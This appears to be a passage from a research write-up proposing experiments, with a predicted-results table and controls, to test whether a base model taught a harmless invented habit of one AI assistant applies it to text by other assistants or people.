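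A direct test would teach a base model a new fact about one assistant and check whether it applies the fact to others. Marks and colleagues describe a precedent by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of this. The experiment could use a similar method:

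1. Choose a base model with a recent training corpus and a harmless invented habit, such as giving all distances in nautical miles.
2. Continue pretraining on documents which report that Claude has this habit, without including any of Claude's writing.
3. Collect answers to the same prompts from Claude, GPT and people. Remove all names and anything that shows the habit.
4. Have the model read each answer up to a point where a distance comes next, and measure how much the extra training raised the probability of nautical miles.
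5. Repeat the experiment with a new copy of the base model that learns the habit as a fact about GPT.

| Writer of the answer | One type | Several unconnected types | Nested types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | rises | rises | rises most |
| GPT | rises equally | no change | rises less |
| People | no change | no change | no change |

The new documents would probably make nautical miles somewhat more likely everywhere, so the increase after human answers should be subtracted from the other two increases. Answers that carry Claude's name would show whether the model had learned the habit at all. Pythia could be a further control, because its corpus predates ChatGPT and it should have no way to connect Claude's style with Claude's name.

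Another test would vary the length of the answers. If the predictor has learned nested types, one sentence by Claude may be enough to identify the writer only as an AI assistant, so the predictor should give the habit almost as high a probability as it would after one sentence by GPT. After several hundred tokens, it should have identified the model family, and the two probabilities should have moved apart. If it has learned a single type, they would stay close at every length.

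A smaller experiment could replace the assumed 0.02 nats with a measured value. Researchers could give a base model one answer by Claude or by GPT as context, then measure its loss on a second answer by Claude on a different topic. If the loss is lower after the Claude answer than after the GPT answer, the difference per token is the gain from having context from the same model family. But this would not settle the main question, because a model can continue a pattern of headings or short sentences without identifying who wrote them.

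Developers who train a model from scratch could measure more directly which authors it predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests inserting labels with each document's date and web address at random points in the training text. Anyone could then start such a label partway through a new text and see which sources the model predicts. If the labels also named the author, the same method would give the model's probability for each author after any token.
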